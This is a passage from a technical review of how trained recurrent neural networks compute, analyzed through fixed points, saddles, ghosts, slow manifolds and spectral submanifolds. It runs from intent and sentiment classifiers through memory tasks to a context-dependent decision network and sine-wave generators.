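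The same distinction predicts an error that the intent studies did not look for. If the search found all the attractors of a 16-unit GRU, a long period of zero input after the last word of a request must bring the state to one of three points, so the network can then give at most three of the seven labels. The sentiment networks should not have this problem, since a line of fixed points preserves intermediate positions. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* reports that adding 50 padding tokens to the end of every review lowered the test accuracy of a GRU trained on Yelp by only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews.

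The label depends on the readout as well as on the position of the final state. The 2026 study also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, about 74% of which have the same intent, asking about flights. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct group, with a silhouette score of 0.56, but their readout vector was poorly aligned with it (a cosine of 0.57), and the network classified only two of the eight in the test set correctly. Questions about aircraft overlapped with other groups (a silhouette score of −0.13), but their readout vector was well aligned (a cosine of 0.91), and the network classified six of nine correctly. These samples are very small, and the cosine leaves out the length of the readout vector, which also affects its product with the final state. The study gives no fixed-point counts for ATIS, so it does not show whether rare intents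 lack attractors of their own.

### Fixed points under a changing input

All the fixed points in these studies belong to networks with the input held at zero. During a sentence, every word defines its own map with its own fixed points and boundaries. Near a saddle, for example, let the coordinate along the unstable direction follow

x(t+1) = 1.44x(t) + u

where u is the push from the current word. At zero input the boundary is at x = 0, so a state at −0.1 belongs to the outcome on the left. Two words that each push by 0.1 take this state to −0.044 and then to 0.037, on the other side. Under a constant push of 0.1 the boundary lies at −0.23, and the state was on the right of it from the start.

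The zero-input boundary correctly predicts what happens after the last input. This is enough for the flip-flop but not for a text classifier, whose label depends on the state at the last word.

The frozen picture can still predict the path during a sentence if the state stays close to the fixed points and each word pushes it by about the same amount wherever it is. A line attractor helps with both, because a push along the line leaves the state near another fixed point with similar properties. Near a saddle, the effect of the same push grows. With the eigenvalue of 1.44, a small error in predicting one word's push is about six times as large five steps later.

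Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the first condition by starting the LSTM from states chosen at random from those it had visited, then running it without input. Its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, and often changed slowly from the start. They also checked that zero is a reasonable constant input. The average of all the word vectors lies within 0.008 of zero, and using it instead did not change the results.

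They then compared the LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, using real words as input. After one step, the two states differed by around 10% of the state's length. This is weaker support for the approximation than it seems, because the error is measured against the length of the whole state rather than how far the word moved it. If a word moves the state by only a few per cent of its length, predicting no movement would do at least as well.

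The linear approximation's errors accumulated over many steps and the trajectories diverged, so it classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model is not too simple for the task, since one trained directly on it was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The frozen fixed points are therefore useful for explaining what the network accumulates, but not for classifying reviews in its place.

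Aitken and colleagues avoided the linear approximation by measuring how far each word moved the state in the running network. In the classifier with three news topics, "football" moved the state towards the sport corner of the triangle by a similar amount wherever the state was. This supports the second condition directly, at least for words whose meaning depends little on their neighbours.

Words such as "not" change how the network responds to the words that follow. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* shows that, in the GRU trained on Yelp, "not" and "extremely" push the state away from the line of fixed points, into a region where K, the response to the next word, is different. After "not", a positive word has a less positive effect and a negative word a less negative one. The state returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps, and the change in meaning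 fades as it does. Two dimensions at right angles to the line capture 96% of the variance of these excursions. A plot of the first two principal components shows the line clearly but not the excursions.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the state's component in these directions at every step. Accuracy fell by roughly four percentage points, about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review. Removing randomly chosen directions had a negligible effect. They also gave a bag-of-words classifier fading modifier effects and extra weight for words at the beginning and end of a review. This raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. The fixed points at zero input were still useful as the reference for measuring the excursions, but they would not have shown the effect of "not" by themselves.

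The intent studies did not test their saddles in this way. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues set out three steps: find the fixed points under a constant input, analyze the linear dynamics around them, and study how changing inputs alter the motion. They carried out the first step and the eigenvalue test that identifies the saddles. They suggest that sentences visit a hierarchy of saddles on their way to a label, but they base this on the presence of saddles with an index above 1, not on measured trajectories.

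One reason for doubt is that the requests are short. In the two-dimensional system of the first section, whose unstable eigenvalue is 1.44 per step, a trajectory stayed near the saddle for nearly 13 steps, which is more than the number of words in many requests. A saddle could still matter over fewer steps by amplifying the effect of an early word such as "play" or "rate". One could test this by measuring how close the state comes to each saddle as the network reads the words, then applying the push test suggested for the flip-flop.

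## Computation without exact fixed points

The sentiment networks kept their running total on a line of points that were only approximately fixed. Sussillo and Barak had already found a similar structure in a network that computes a moving average. This network receives pulses with values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and after each pulse it must output the average of the last two values. To do this, it has to store both the latest value and the one before it, because their average alone is not enough to compute the next output. After pulses of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, it should output 0.4, but it must also retain the 0.6 to average with the third pulse.

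An engineer could build this memory as a *plane attractor*, the two-dimensional counterpart of a line attractor. Sussillo and Barak instead trained a randomly connected network of 100 units, adjusting all its weights until the mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, then looked for slow points. Those with q ≤ 10⁻⁴ formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each slow point, two eigenvalues of the Jacobian were close to zero, while deviations in the other 98 directions decayed quickly.

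The search found only two fixed points on the sheet. One is an attractor, and the other is a saddle of index 1 whose unstable direction lies along the sheet. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from many of the slow points, the state drifted along the sheet in a pattern organised by these two points. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for this drift to matter, so this saddle, unlike those in the flip-flop, does not affect normal operation. It shapes how the stored values would decay if the network had to hold them far longer than its task requires.

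Even these two points may not be exact fixed points. The search stopped at a q of about 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak concede that both could be ghosts. At that value the state moves at less than 10⁻¹⁰ per second, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

### Replacing the network with linear systems

To test whether the slow points explain the computation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a succession of linear systems. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. At every time step, they found the slow point closest to the current state and updated the state using the linear approximation around that point. They used the full network during each one-second pulse, because the input was too strong for the approximation, and the linear systems for the 20 seconds that followed.

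After a pulse, the network has to shift the latest value into the previous value's place and store the new value as the latest. The mean squared difference between the linear systems and the network was 0.074 for the shifted value and 0.0067 for the new one, which means typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.08 for pulses between −1 and 1. The linear systems thus store a new value fairly accurately but shift the old one only roughly. Each comparison covered a single pulse, so the test does not show whether the errors would build up over a sequence of pulses, as they did in the linear approximation of the sentiment LSTM.

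Sussillo and Barak also tested whether the sheet depends on finely tuned weights by adding random noise to every recurrent connection. With a noise standard deviation of 0.006, the memory became much less precise and the output drifted visibly between pulses, but the mean squared error still averaged less than 0.01. The sheet that holds the memory survived in about the same place, although q rose at all its slow points and a fixed point appeared away from the sheet.

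### What remains when a saddle and an attractor vanish

Sussillo and Barak use a second two-dimensional system to show how a ghost arises:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Both velocities are zero if x₂ = x₁ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. For negative a this gives two fixed points, at x₁ = ½ ± √(−a). The one with the larger x₁ is an attractor (a *node*) and the other is a saddle. They move toward each other as a increases and merge at (½, ½) when a = 0, in a *saddle-node bifurcation*. For positive a there is no fixed point, but q still has a local minimum of a²/4 at (½, ½ + a/2), which is the ghost.

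The Jacobian at the ghost has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0 and −2 (the authors' manuscript prints −√2 for the second). Deviations along the direction (1, −1) shrink as e^(−2t), so nearby trajectories quickly gather in a narrow channel along the direction (1, 1). Let s be the average of x₁ − ½ and x₂ − ½, which measures position along the channel. For small a,

ds/dt ≈ −(a + s²)/2

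The time to pass through the whole channel is the integral of 2/(a + s²) over s, which is 2π/√a. This is 63 time units at a = 0.01 and 628 at a = 0.0001.

The linear approximation at the ghost leaves out s², so it predicts a steady drift at the initial speed. For a = 0.0001, s would take 20,000 time units to change by 1 at that speed, but in the full system it takes only about 310 because the state speeds up as it leaves. Linearizing at a ghost therefore describes how trajectories gather there but doesn't predict how long they stay.

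A long delay at a saddle requires a finely adjusted starting state, whereas all trajectories that pass through the whole channel at a ghost take about the same time, which depends on the parameter a. A network can therefore set a delay through its weights and produce it from many starting states.

### Learning to wait

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use this property to explain why recurrent networks often learn memory tasks abruptly after a long period with little progress. They define a slow point as a local minimum of q above zero, and call it a ghost only if it is also stable in every direction transverse to the flow. In practice, they look for a Jacobian with one eigenvalue of about zero and no others with positive real parts.

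Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, note that ghosts have no generally accepted definition. Their definition requires that the ghost become a saddle-node, the merged fixed point found at a = 0 in the example, at nearby parameter values. They add this requirement because most long transients, including slow passages near saddles, also involve low speeds and an eventual departure. The definition allows ghosts to have unstable directions, because a saddle-node can have them too.

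Dinc and colleagues' narrower definition lets them reduce a network of any size to one equation. Because Jᵀ maps the velocity to zero at a ghost, the motion along the velocity has no linear term. Deviations in the other directions decay. After rescaling, the position κ along the slow direction obeys

dκ/dt = r + κ²

up to higher-order terms. In the two-dimensional example, r = a/4. A state that starts at the ghost escapes after π/(2√r), half the time of a full passage.

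Dinc and colleagues then train this equation to keep its output at 0 until time T and at 1 from T to 2T, with r as the only adjustable parameter. The ideal value is r* = π²/(4T²), which makes the escape happen at T. When the output switches sharply, the loss is the difference between T and the escape time. But if r falls below r*/4, the escape comes after 2T and the output stays at 0 throughout. Small changes in r then have no effect on the loss, and training stops. They call this range the *no-learning zone*.

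The abrupt improvement follows from the shape of the loss. For T = 100, with r starting at 10r* and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the loss fell suddenly around epoch 1,500. According to the paper's formula for the gradient, about 90% of the updates are needed to reduce r from 10r* to 4r*, which lowers the loss only from 0.68T to 0.5T. The remaining 10% bring the loss close to zero. Since r stays positive, no fixed point appears or disappears during the fall.

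The gradient is largest near the ideal value r*, so a large learning rate can move r from there into the no-learning zone. This happens at learning rates above 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, which matches the simulations. If the loss is averaged over time, as is usual, the limit falls as T⁻⁴, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16.

Dinc and colleagues tested these predictions in networks of 100 units. They first restricted the recurrent weights to rank one, which reduces the dynamics to a single variable. With a low learning rate, a ghost formed as the loss fell. This network had exactly one fixed point after every epoch, so its ghost did not come from a pair of fixed points earlier in training. With a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation created new fixed points and the network got stuck.

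Of 100 rank-one networks also trained at a learning rate of 0.02, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 ended in the no-learning zone, so at least 22 learned the task and then lost it. Making the output switch less sharply allowed the stuck networks to recover, which supports the explanation that the gradient had vanished because the output was saturated at the wrong value. Removing the rank restriction raised the critical learning rate nearly 100-fold but did not eliminate the problem.

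The evidence is weaker for tasks that require more than a delay. In one task, the network receives one of two cues and must report which one after a pause. When a rank-two network learned this task, its loss fell suddenly twice. The first fall coincided with a bifurcation that created an attractor for each answer, and ghosts, one per cue, appeared only with the second. In a network with unrestricted weights, the main fall coincided with two new fixed points, and a ghost appeared only during later refinement. This ghost delayed the response to one cue, while the network delayed its response to the other by sending the state along a curved path. Ghosts explain how these networks learned to time their responses, but not how they first learned to tell the cues apart.

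Networks have other ways to bridge a delay. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to test how the critical learning rate depends on the delay. Some networks used surfaces of slow points and others used *limit cycles*, closed loops that the state travels around repeatedly. Which mechanism a network used depended on the learning rate and on details of the task, such as whether the task continues for a period after the response.

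### Why a broken line still holds a memory

A ghost can delay a response, but the moving-average network has to preserve values from a continuous range. Neuroscientists have long used *continuous attractors* for this purpose. These are lines, rings or sheets on which every point is fixed. The objection is that almost any change in the weights destroys the fixed points. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) reply that a similar structure usually survives, along which the network's state drifts slowly enough for memory.

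Their example has two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every point between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store any number between −1 and 1 as the difference d = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose the strength of the inhibition changes from 1 to 1 + ε. While both units are active, the sum and the difference of the activities obey

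d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = 2 − (2 + ε)(x₁ + x₂)

dd/dt = εd

The sum still converges quickly, but to 2/(2 + ε) instead of 1. The line moves only slightly because the strong attraction towards it counters the change. Nothing counters the change along the line, so even a tiny ε sets every point except the middle one in motion. If ε is positive, the middle becomes a saddle and the two ends become attractors. If ε is negative, the middle is the only attractor. In both cases, a curve close to the original line remains invariant, and trajectories along it connect any remaining fixed points.

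A theorem by Neil Fenichel generalizes this to smooth systems in which the continuous attractor is bounded and draws in nearby states at a rate above some positive minimum. After any sufficiently small change to the system, an attracting invariant manifold of the same shape remains nearby, but the fixed points may disappear. The moving-average network behaved similarly under weight noise, although its sheet consisted of slow points even before the noise was added.

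The memory error depends on the speed along the surviving manifold. Ságodi and colleagues show that, averaged over all stored values, the state moves by at most

t × (largest speed along the manifold)

in time t. With ε = 0.01 in the example, a stored difference of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after 10 time units. After 100 it has reached 1, so only the sign of the original value is left. Over long times the bound says little, because the state cannot move further than the manifold extends. The attractors then decide what survives.

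If the fixed points on a perturbed ring attractor are isolated and nondegenerate, attractors and saddles must alternate around the ring, because the flow between two neighbours runs from one to the other. If no fixed points remain, the ring is a limit cycle. Ságodi and colleagues randomly perturbed a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction and found that the ring always stayed intact, with between 2 and 12 fixed points on it. Marraffa and colleagues reinterpret an apparent ring attractor in a trained network as a loop that connects two fixed points and lies inside a two-dimensional spectral submanifold.

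To see whether training produces such structures, Ságodi and colleagues trained several types of network either to track a direction from its angular velocity or to remember a target's position on a circle. Every solution had a slow manifold with the shape of the remembered variable, in most cases a ring with separate fixed points. Networks trained on tracking for 256 steps had errors within the predicted bound over that period, but networks with similar errors could diverge later. The long-run average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. A stored direction eventually shifts by up to 45 degrees with four evenly spaced attractors and by up to 15 degrees with twelve.

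These results are limited because the researchers added noise to the state during training, which favours attracting manifolds, and described the shapes in detail only for a representative set of networks. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, also found mostly alternating attractors and saddles in GRUs and LSTMs trained on the tracking task. They proposed a network in which a second population divides the activity of the first. On the target task, its largest speed along the ring was only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn that task, so there is no directly comparable figure for them.

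### How slow is slow enough

All these accounts need a criterion for "slow", and researchers choose very different ones. *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow-fast systems* (2016) accepts fixed points with q up to about 10⁻¹², while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰ for a q defined without the factor of ½. Sussillo and Barak used cut-offs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ for the moving-average network alone. These differences give some support to Marraffa and colleagues' objection that such thresholds are subjective. Even a strict threshold can mislead, since in the two-dimensional example a cut-off of 10⁻¹² classifies the ghost as a fixed point once a passage takes longer than about 4,400 time units.

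Sussillo and Barak argue that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so a slow point may be adequate for as long as the task lasts. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) adds that a fixed point holds a state forever but training covers only a finite time, so one should expect approximate fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues similarly argue that if an animal has to hold a memory for a few tens of seconds, a drift that takes 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect.

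The reasoning behind the drift estimates for the text classifiers gives a general rule for choosing the cut-off on q. If a task lasts for a time T and tolerates a shift of e, the cut-off should be about e²/(2T²). In the moving-average network, pulses are up to 30 seconds apart. At constant speed, a state with q = 10⁻⁴ would move 0.42 in that time, one with q = 10⁻⁷ would move 0.013, and one with q = 10⁻¹⁰ would move 0.0004. The loosest cut-off is useful for showing the extent of the sheet, but it is too loose to guarantee that states on the sheet can hold a memory. The value of 10⁻¹⁰ that Sussillo and Barak used for their linear systems is easily strict enough.

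The calculation overestimates the damage if the state is moving back towards the sheet, because such motion need not change the stored values, and underestimates it at a ghost, where the state accelerates as it leaves. Ságodi and colleagues avoid both errors by using the largest speed along the whole manifold, but they first identify the manifold by selecting slow parts of trajectories, which again requires a threshold.

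In the navigation study, the researchers chose the cut-off by letting the network run for extra steps under an averaged input and checking how well they could decode an agent's position from the resulting states. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which suggested that further settling would lead to fixed points irrelevant to the task. This method bases the cut-off on the information the network needs, but it requires knowing in advance which variable to decode.

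A criterion based on duration also makes the description of a network depend on the timescale considered. Predicting how the moving-average network behaves over delays much longer than those in training requires knowing the attractor and the saddle on its sheet, even if the sheet alone explains the network's performance on the task.

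## A decision network described in two ways

The sentiment classifiers and the moving-average network keep their values on lines and sheets that researchers located by numerical search. In some simpler networks, a short calculation from the weights gives an exact line. These simpler networks help explain a disagreement about how a trained network makes decisions.

### An exactly invariant line

In a *rank-one* network, two vectors m and n determine every connection: the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that combine such a matrix with random connections. Without the random part, the state obeys

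dx/dt = −x + m (n·φ(x))/N

where φ acts on each unit separately. The dot product is a single number, so the feedback always points along m. Now write the state as x = κm + z, with z perpendicular to m. The feedback adds nothing to z, which therefore shrinks as e^(−t), while κ obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ φ(mᵢκ + zᵢ)

If z starts at zero, it stays at zero. The line of states κm is therefore an invariant manifold, and one equation in κ describes the whole network on that line. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding equations in R variables for a matrix of rank R. These equations hold for any finite number of units and any choice of weights.

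Now let n = cm, |m|² = N and φ = tanh. The Jacobian at the origin, −I + cmmᵀ/N, has eigenvalue c − 1 along m and eigenvalue −1 in the N − 1 directions perpendicular to m. If c is greater than 1, the origin is a saddle of index 1. Along the line, the feedback (c/N) Σᵢ mᵢ tanh(mᵢκ) then has a slope greater than 1 at the origin but levels off, so it equals κ exactly once on each side. Both points are attractors. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic likewise find two stable states when the overlap m·n/N, which here equals c, is large enough.

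If every mᵢ is 1 or −1, the equation on the line becomes dκ/dt = −κ + c tanh κ. With c = 2, the saddle at κ = 0 has an unstable eigenvalue of 1, and the attractors lie at κ = ±1.915.

Although the invariant line is straight, the boundary between the basins is curved. In a network of three units with m = (1, 1, 1), the state (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to m, so κ = 0 and the state's projection onto the line is at the saddle. But tanh(2) − 2 tanh(1) is −0.56, so the feedback makes κ negative, and the state ends at the negative attractor. The perpendicular projection of a state onto an invariant line therefore does not always show where the state will go.

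A constant input bm adds b to the equation for κ. With b = 0.1, the saddle moves to κ = −0.101, so a state that starts at the origin goes to the positive attractor. A state that starts at −0.2 still goes to the negative attractor, even though the input pushes it in the positive direction. At b = 0.533 the saddle merges with the negative attractor and both vanish. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed networks that use this effect to detect a stimulus. A strong enough stimulus removes the lower state, and the network jumps to the upper one. An additional input can raise the threshold for the jump, so the same stimulus triggers it in one context but not in another.

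Higher rank allows more saddles but not necessarily more attractors. Beiran and colleagues analyzed large networks in which every unit's weights come from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution. If the connection matrix has distinct real eigenvalues, each eigenvalue above 1 creates a pair of fixed points, but only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable. With eigenvalues of 3 and 2, for example, the fixed points for 2 are saddles with an unstable eigenvalue of 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Networks with several groups of units, each with its own distribution, can have more than two attractors.

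### The line attractor and the selection vector

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, asked how the same stimulus can determine a choice in one context and have almost no effect in another. They trained two macaques to watch moving colored dots and report either the direction of motion or the color, depending on a cue. They recorded 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They also trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network receives two noisy sensory inputs and a context input, and must make a binary choice based only on the relevant sensory input.

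In the recordings of motion evidence, irrelevant evidence reached the prefrontal cortex instead of being filtered out earlier. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion displaced the population's state further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it hardly affected the choice. The motion and choice axes also stayed almost the same in both contexts. The recordings of color evidence from the other monkey were ambiguous. While the dots were visible, the state moved along the choice axis in an arc, first away from the axis and then back.

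Mante and colleagues explain their trained network with "an approximate line attractor and a 'selection vector'". The line stores the accumulated evidence, much like the line of fixed points in the sentiment networks, and the selection vector determines how far an input moves the state along it. Selection and accumulation are therefore parts of the same process. In the linear approximation, the selection vector is the left eigenvector ℓ of the slowest mode, so a push p eventually moves the state by ℓ·p along the line.

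Extending the two-unit example from the section on text classifiers shows how context can change the selection. Let J have the rows (1, a) and (0, 0.5). The line of fixed points runs along (1, 0) for any value of a, but the left eigenvector is (1, 2a). A push of (0, 1), at right angles to the line, eventually moves the state by 2 along the line if a = 1 and by 0 if a = 0. A context cue that changes a can thus determine whether an input moves the state along the line, without changing the input or the line. With a = 1, the state leaves the line and returns to it further along, as in the arcs that Mante and colleagues recorded.

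The context could also change the input itself. If the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the two contexts, the difference between the displacements is

ℓ₁·p₁ − ℓ₂·p₂ = ½(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)·(p₁ + p₂) + ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)·(p₁ − p₂)

The term with ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ comes from a change in the selection vector, and the term with p₁ − p₂ comes from a change in the input. A network can use both. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* linearizes trained networks around their fixed points and finds that each unit's gain, which measures how strongly it responds to small changes, affects both the Jacobian and the input term.

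According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, researchers cannot tell from existing neurophysiological data whether an animal's brain changes the selection vector or the sensory input. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found that a model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics performed as well as one with context-dependent inputs. In a trained network, however, researchers know all the weights and can calculate the fixed points directly.

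### Spectral submanifolds

Marraffa and colleagues, including Mante, reanalyzed the 100-unit decision network from 2013. They regard the line attractor as a heuristic, partly because finding it requires a threshold for slow points. Instead, they start from a fixed point and construct a *spectral submanifold*, the smoothest invariant manifold tangent to a chosen set of eigenvectors at that point.

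A two-variable system shows why the definition requires the smoothest one:

dη/dt = −η

dy/dt = −4.5y + η²

Here η decays slowly and y decays quickly. The curve y = aη² is tangent to the η axis, and substituting it into both equations gives −2a = −4.5a + 1, so it is invariant when a = 0.4. The curves y = 0.4η² + C|η|^4.5 are also invariant and tangent to the axis for any constant C. Only the curve with C = 0 has derivatives of every order at the fixed point, and it is the spectral submanifold. Like the manifolds in trained networks, it extends beyond the region where the linear approximation is accurate.

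If the fast rate were 2 instead of 4.5, the condition would become −2a = −2a + 1, which has no solution. The fast eigenvalue, −2, would then be twice the slow eigenvalue, −1, a relation called a *resonance*. Every invariant curve tangent to the η axis would contain a term η² ln|η|, so none would have a second derivative at the fixed point.

For an attracting fixed point, the theory therefore requires that all eigenvalues have negative real parts and that no low-order sum of eigenvalues from the chosen set, repetitions allowed, equals an eigenvalue outside it. The highest order to check grows with the ratio of the fastest decay rate outside the set to the slowest inside it. At a saddle, the condition covers sums of all the eigenvalues, but an unstable manifold exists even if there is a resonance. Exact resonances are unlikely in a trained network, but near-resonances can make the coefficients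 large. In the example, a fast rate of 2.1 would give a = 10.

Marraffa and colleagues use a program called SSMLearn to fit the manifold to simulated trajectories. With positions y measured from the fixed point and a matrix V whose columns span the chosen eigenvectors, the program sets η = Vᵀy and fits

y ≈ Vη + H·(powers of η from order 2 up)

The program chooses the coefficients H to minimise the distance between the trajectories and the manifold. If V is known, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The program then fits a polynomial equation for dη/dt. For a one-dimensional manifold in a 100-unit network, an expansion to order five has 400 coefficients in H, but the equation for dη/dt has only five.

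### One unstable point between two choices

When the sensory inputs are off, the decision network has a stable fixed point near the origin, where trials start. Deviations in one direction decay much more slowly than in all the others, so the state quickly approaches the one-dimensional spectral submanifold for that direction and then moves slowly along it towards the fixed point. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the line of slow points described in 2013 is this submanifold. The two attractors that represent the choices already exist, but the state does not enter their basins before the stimulus.

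With the sensory inputs on, the network has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and one unstable fixed point between them. The unstable point has a single unstable eigenvalue, so it is a saddle of index 1, and its one-dimensional unstable manifold leads to both stable fixed points. A fifth-order model of the motion on this manifold reproduces the network's trajectories with a normalised mean error of about 0.03. For the submanifold with inputs off, the error is about 0.05.

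The input sets the saddle's position on the curve. States that start on one side of the saddle go to the positive choice, and those that start on the other side go to the negative choice. Marraffa and colleagues also mapped the basin boundary within a plane by measuring how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate.

Changing the context moves the saddle too. The researchers set the two sensory inputs to −0.15 and 0.15, which favoured opposite choices, and gradually moved the context cue from one input to the other. The number of fixed points and their stability did not change, but the saddle moved along the curve. States that started near zero switched to the other choice when the two context inputs were equal. When the researchers instead varied the irrelevant sensory input between −0.036 and 0.036, the motion on the curve hardly changed.

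The transition between input off and input on is more complicated, because four saddle-node bifurcations occur close to zero as the relevant input varies from −0.15 to 0.15. Two of them each create an attractor and a saddle, and the other two each remove such a pair. The saddle that separates the choices for negative inputs is therefore a different fixed point from the one that separates them for positive inputs. A submanifold disappears with its fixed point, so Marraffa and colleagues use Fenichel's theorem to show that an attracting one-dimensional manifold persists over the whole range.

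In their bifurcation diagram, the four events occur at inputs between −0.015 and 0.020, a range that includes the weakest inputs used in training, −0.009 and 0.009. If the central attractor still exists at these values, a noise-free network that starts near it would never reach a decision. The description with three fixed points is therefore most reliable for stronger inputs.

### When the input points the wrong way

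When the relevant input is 0.036, the projection of the input vector onto the curve points towards the wrong choice, but the network still chooses correctly. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the decision depends on which side of the unstable point the state starts on, and that the direction of the input does not determine it by itself.

This rules out a simple explanation in which the input pushes the state straight along the curve to the correct attractor. It is weaker evidence against the selection vector, which can also predict an initial movement in the wrong direction. In the two-unit example with a = 1, a push of (−1, 1) projects perpendicularly onto the line at −1, but its dot product with the left eigenvector (1, 2) is +1. The state moves from (−1, 1) to (0, 0.5), then to (0.5, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0).

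SSMLearn calculates the position on the curve by perpendicular projection. If Marraffa and colleagues projected the input the same way, the wrong-way case may be an example of this effect. The sign of ℓ·p for the input of 0.036 would show whether it is. If that sign also corresponds to the wrong choice, the position of the unstable point predicts the decision correctly and the selection vector does not.

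For weak constant inputs, the two accounts may be equivalent. Suppose a saddle has an unstable eigenvalue λ with right eigenvector r and left eigenvector ℓ, scaled so that ℓ·r = 1. A weak constant push p moves the saddle by approximately −J⁻¹p, a shift whose component along r is −(ℓ·p)/λ. The product of p with the selection vector ℓ thus determines how far the saddle moves along r, and its sign determines which side of the saddle a state that started there ends up on. In the rank-one example, the formula gives a shift of −0.1, close to the exact −0.101. The formula fails near a saddle-node bifurcation, where an eigenvalue approaches zero, so it cannot describe how the decision network changes around zero input.

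The accounts make different predictions for states that start away from the centre. On an ideal line attractor, the same input moves every state in the same direction. If the curve contains an unstable point, a state that starts beyond it reaches the wrong choice however long the input lasts. An experimenter could place the state at several points along the curve, switch on the same constant input each time, and see whether the outcome changes at the predicted point. Another test would be to stop the input early. On a line attractor the state would stay where it was, but on the account of Marraffa and colleagues it should drift back if it is still in the basin of the central attractor.

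Fluctuating evidence provides a further test. Near a fixed point, a small push at time t affects the position at a later time T in proportion to e^(λ(T−t)), where λ is the eigenvalue along the curve. Early and late evidence therefore count equally if λ is zero, but early evidence counts more if λ is positive. When λ(T−t) = 1, for example, evidence at time t has 2.7 times the weight of evidence at time T. Mante and colleagues report that their network's output is essentially the bounded temporal integral of the relevant input, which suggests nearly equal weights until the output reaches its bound. Marraffa and colleagues kept the sensory input constant when they studied the choices, so their results do not show how the network weighs evidence that changes during a trial.

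The reanalysis better describes where the state can go and where the choices separate. The selection vector is still useful for explaining why the network responds to one input and ignores another.

### From an unstable spiral to a sine wave

Both approaches have also been useful for oscillations, where they complement each other. Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of each of the 51 oscillations of their 200-unit sine-wave network. Each point has 198 stable directions and two unstable ones. The unstable eigenvalues form a complex pair, so the state spirals outwards. Their imaginary part, which gives the frequency of the spiral, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

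The match is surprising because the oscillation is far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak checked the linear approximation along the trajectories and found the linear term was always at least twice as large as the quadratic term. But a linear unstable spiral grows forever, so the approximation cannot explain why the sine wave has a stable amplitude.

Nonlinear feedback can also change the frequency. Beiran and colleagues calculated this change for large rank-two networks whose connection matrix has the eigenvalues σ ± iω. Near the origin the state rotates at frequency ω, but on the final cycle it rotates at ω/σ. If σ = 1.25, for example, a frequency of 0.8 falls to 0.64. The close match in the sine-wave network therefore shows that the nonlinearity has little effect on that network's frequency, though it may have more in others.

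For the four slowest oscillations, Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the trajectory. The rule about even and odd indices from the flip-flop section requires an odd number of fixed points, provided no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the search probably missed at least one in each of these four cases.

Marraffa and colleagues modeled the whole oscillation in a different, 100-unit sine-wave network. Its fixed point also has two unstable directions, so its unstable manifold is a surface. On this surface, the fitted polynomial model has a limit cycle that attracts all the trajectories around it, which explains the stable amplitude. The model also explains the frequency. For a target of 1.9 Hz, it oscillates at 1.92 Hz and the network at 1.91 Hz.

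The trajectory error of this model is much larger, at about 0.5. One likely reason is that small differences in frequency add up over time. For example, two oscillations that differ by 0.01 Hz are half a cycle apart after 50 seconds. A model with a low frequency error may therefore still fail to predict the state at a particular moment.

### A ring that leads to one attractor

The third network that Marraffa and colleagues studied has 256 units and performs several tasks. In one, it must remember an angle during a delay. Earlier researchers described a circle of slow points in this network as a ring attractor.

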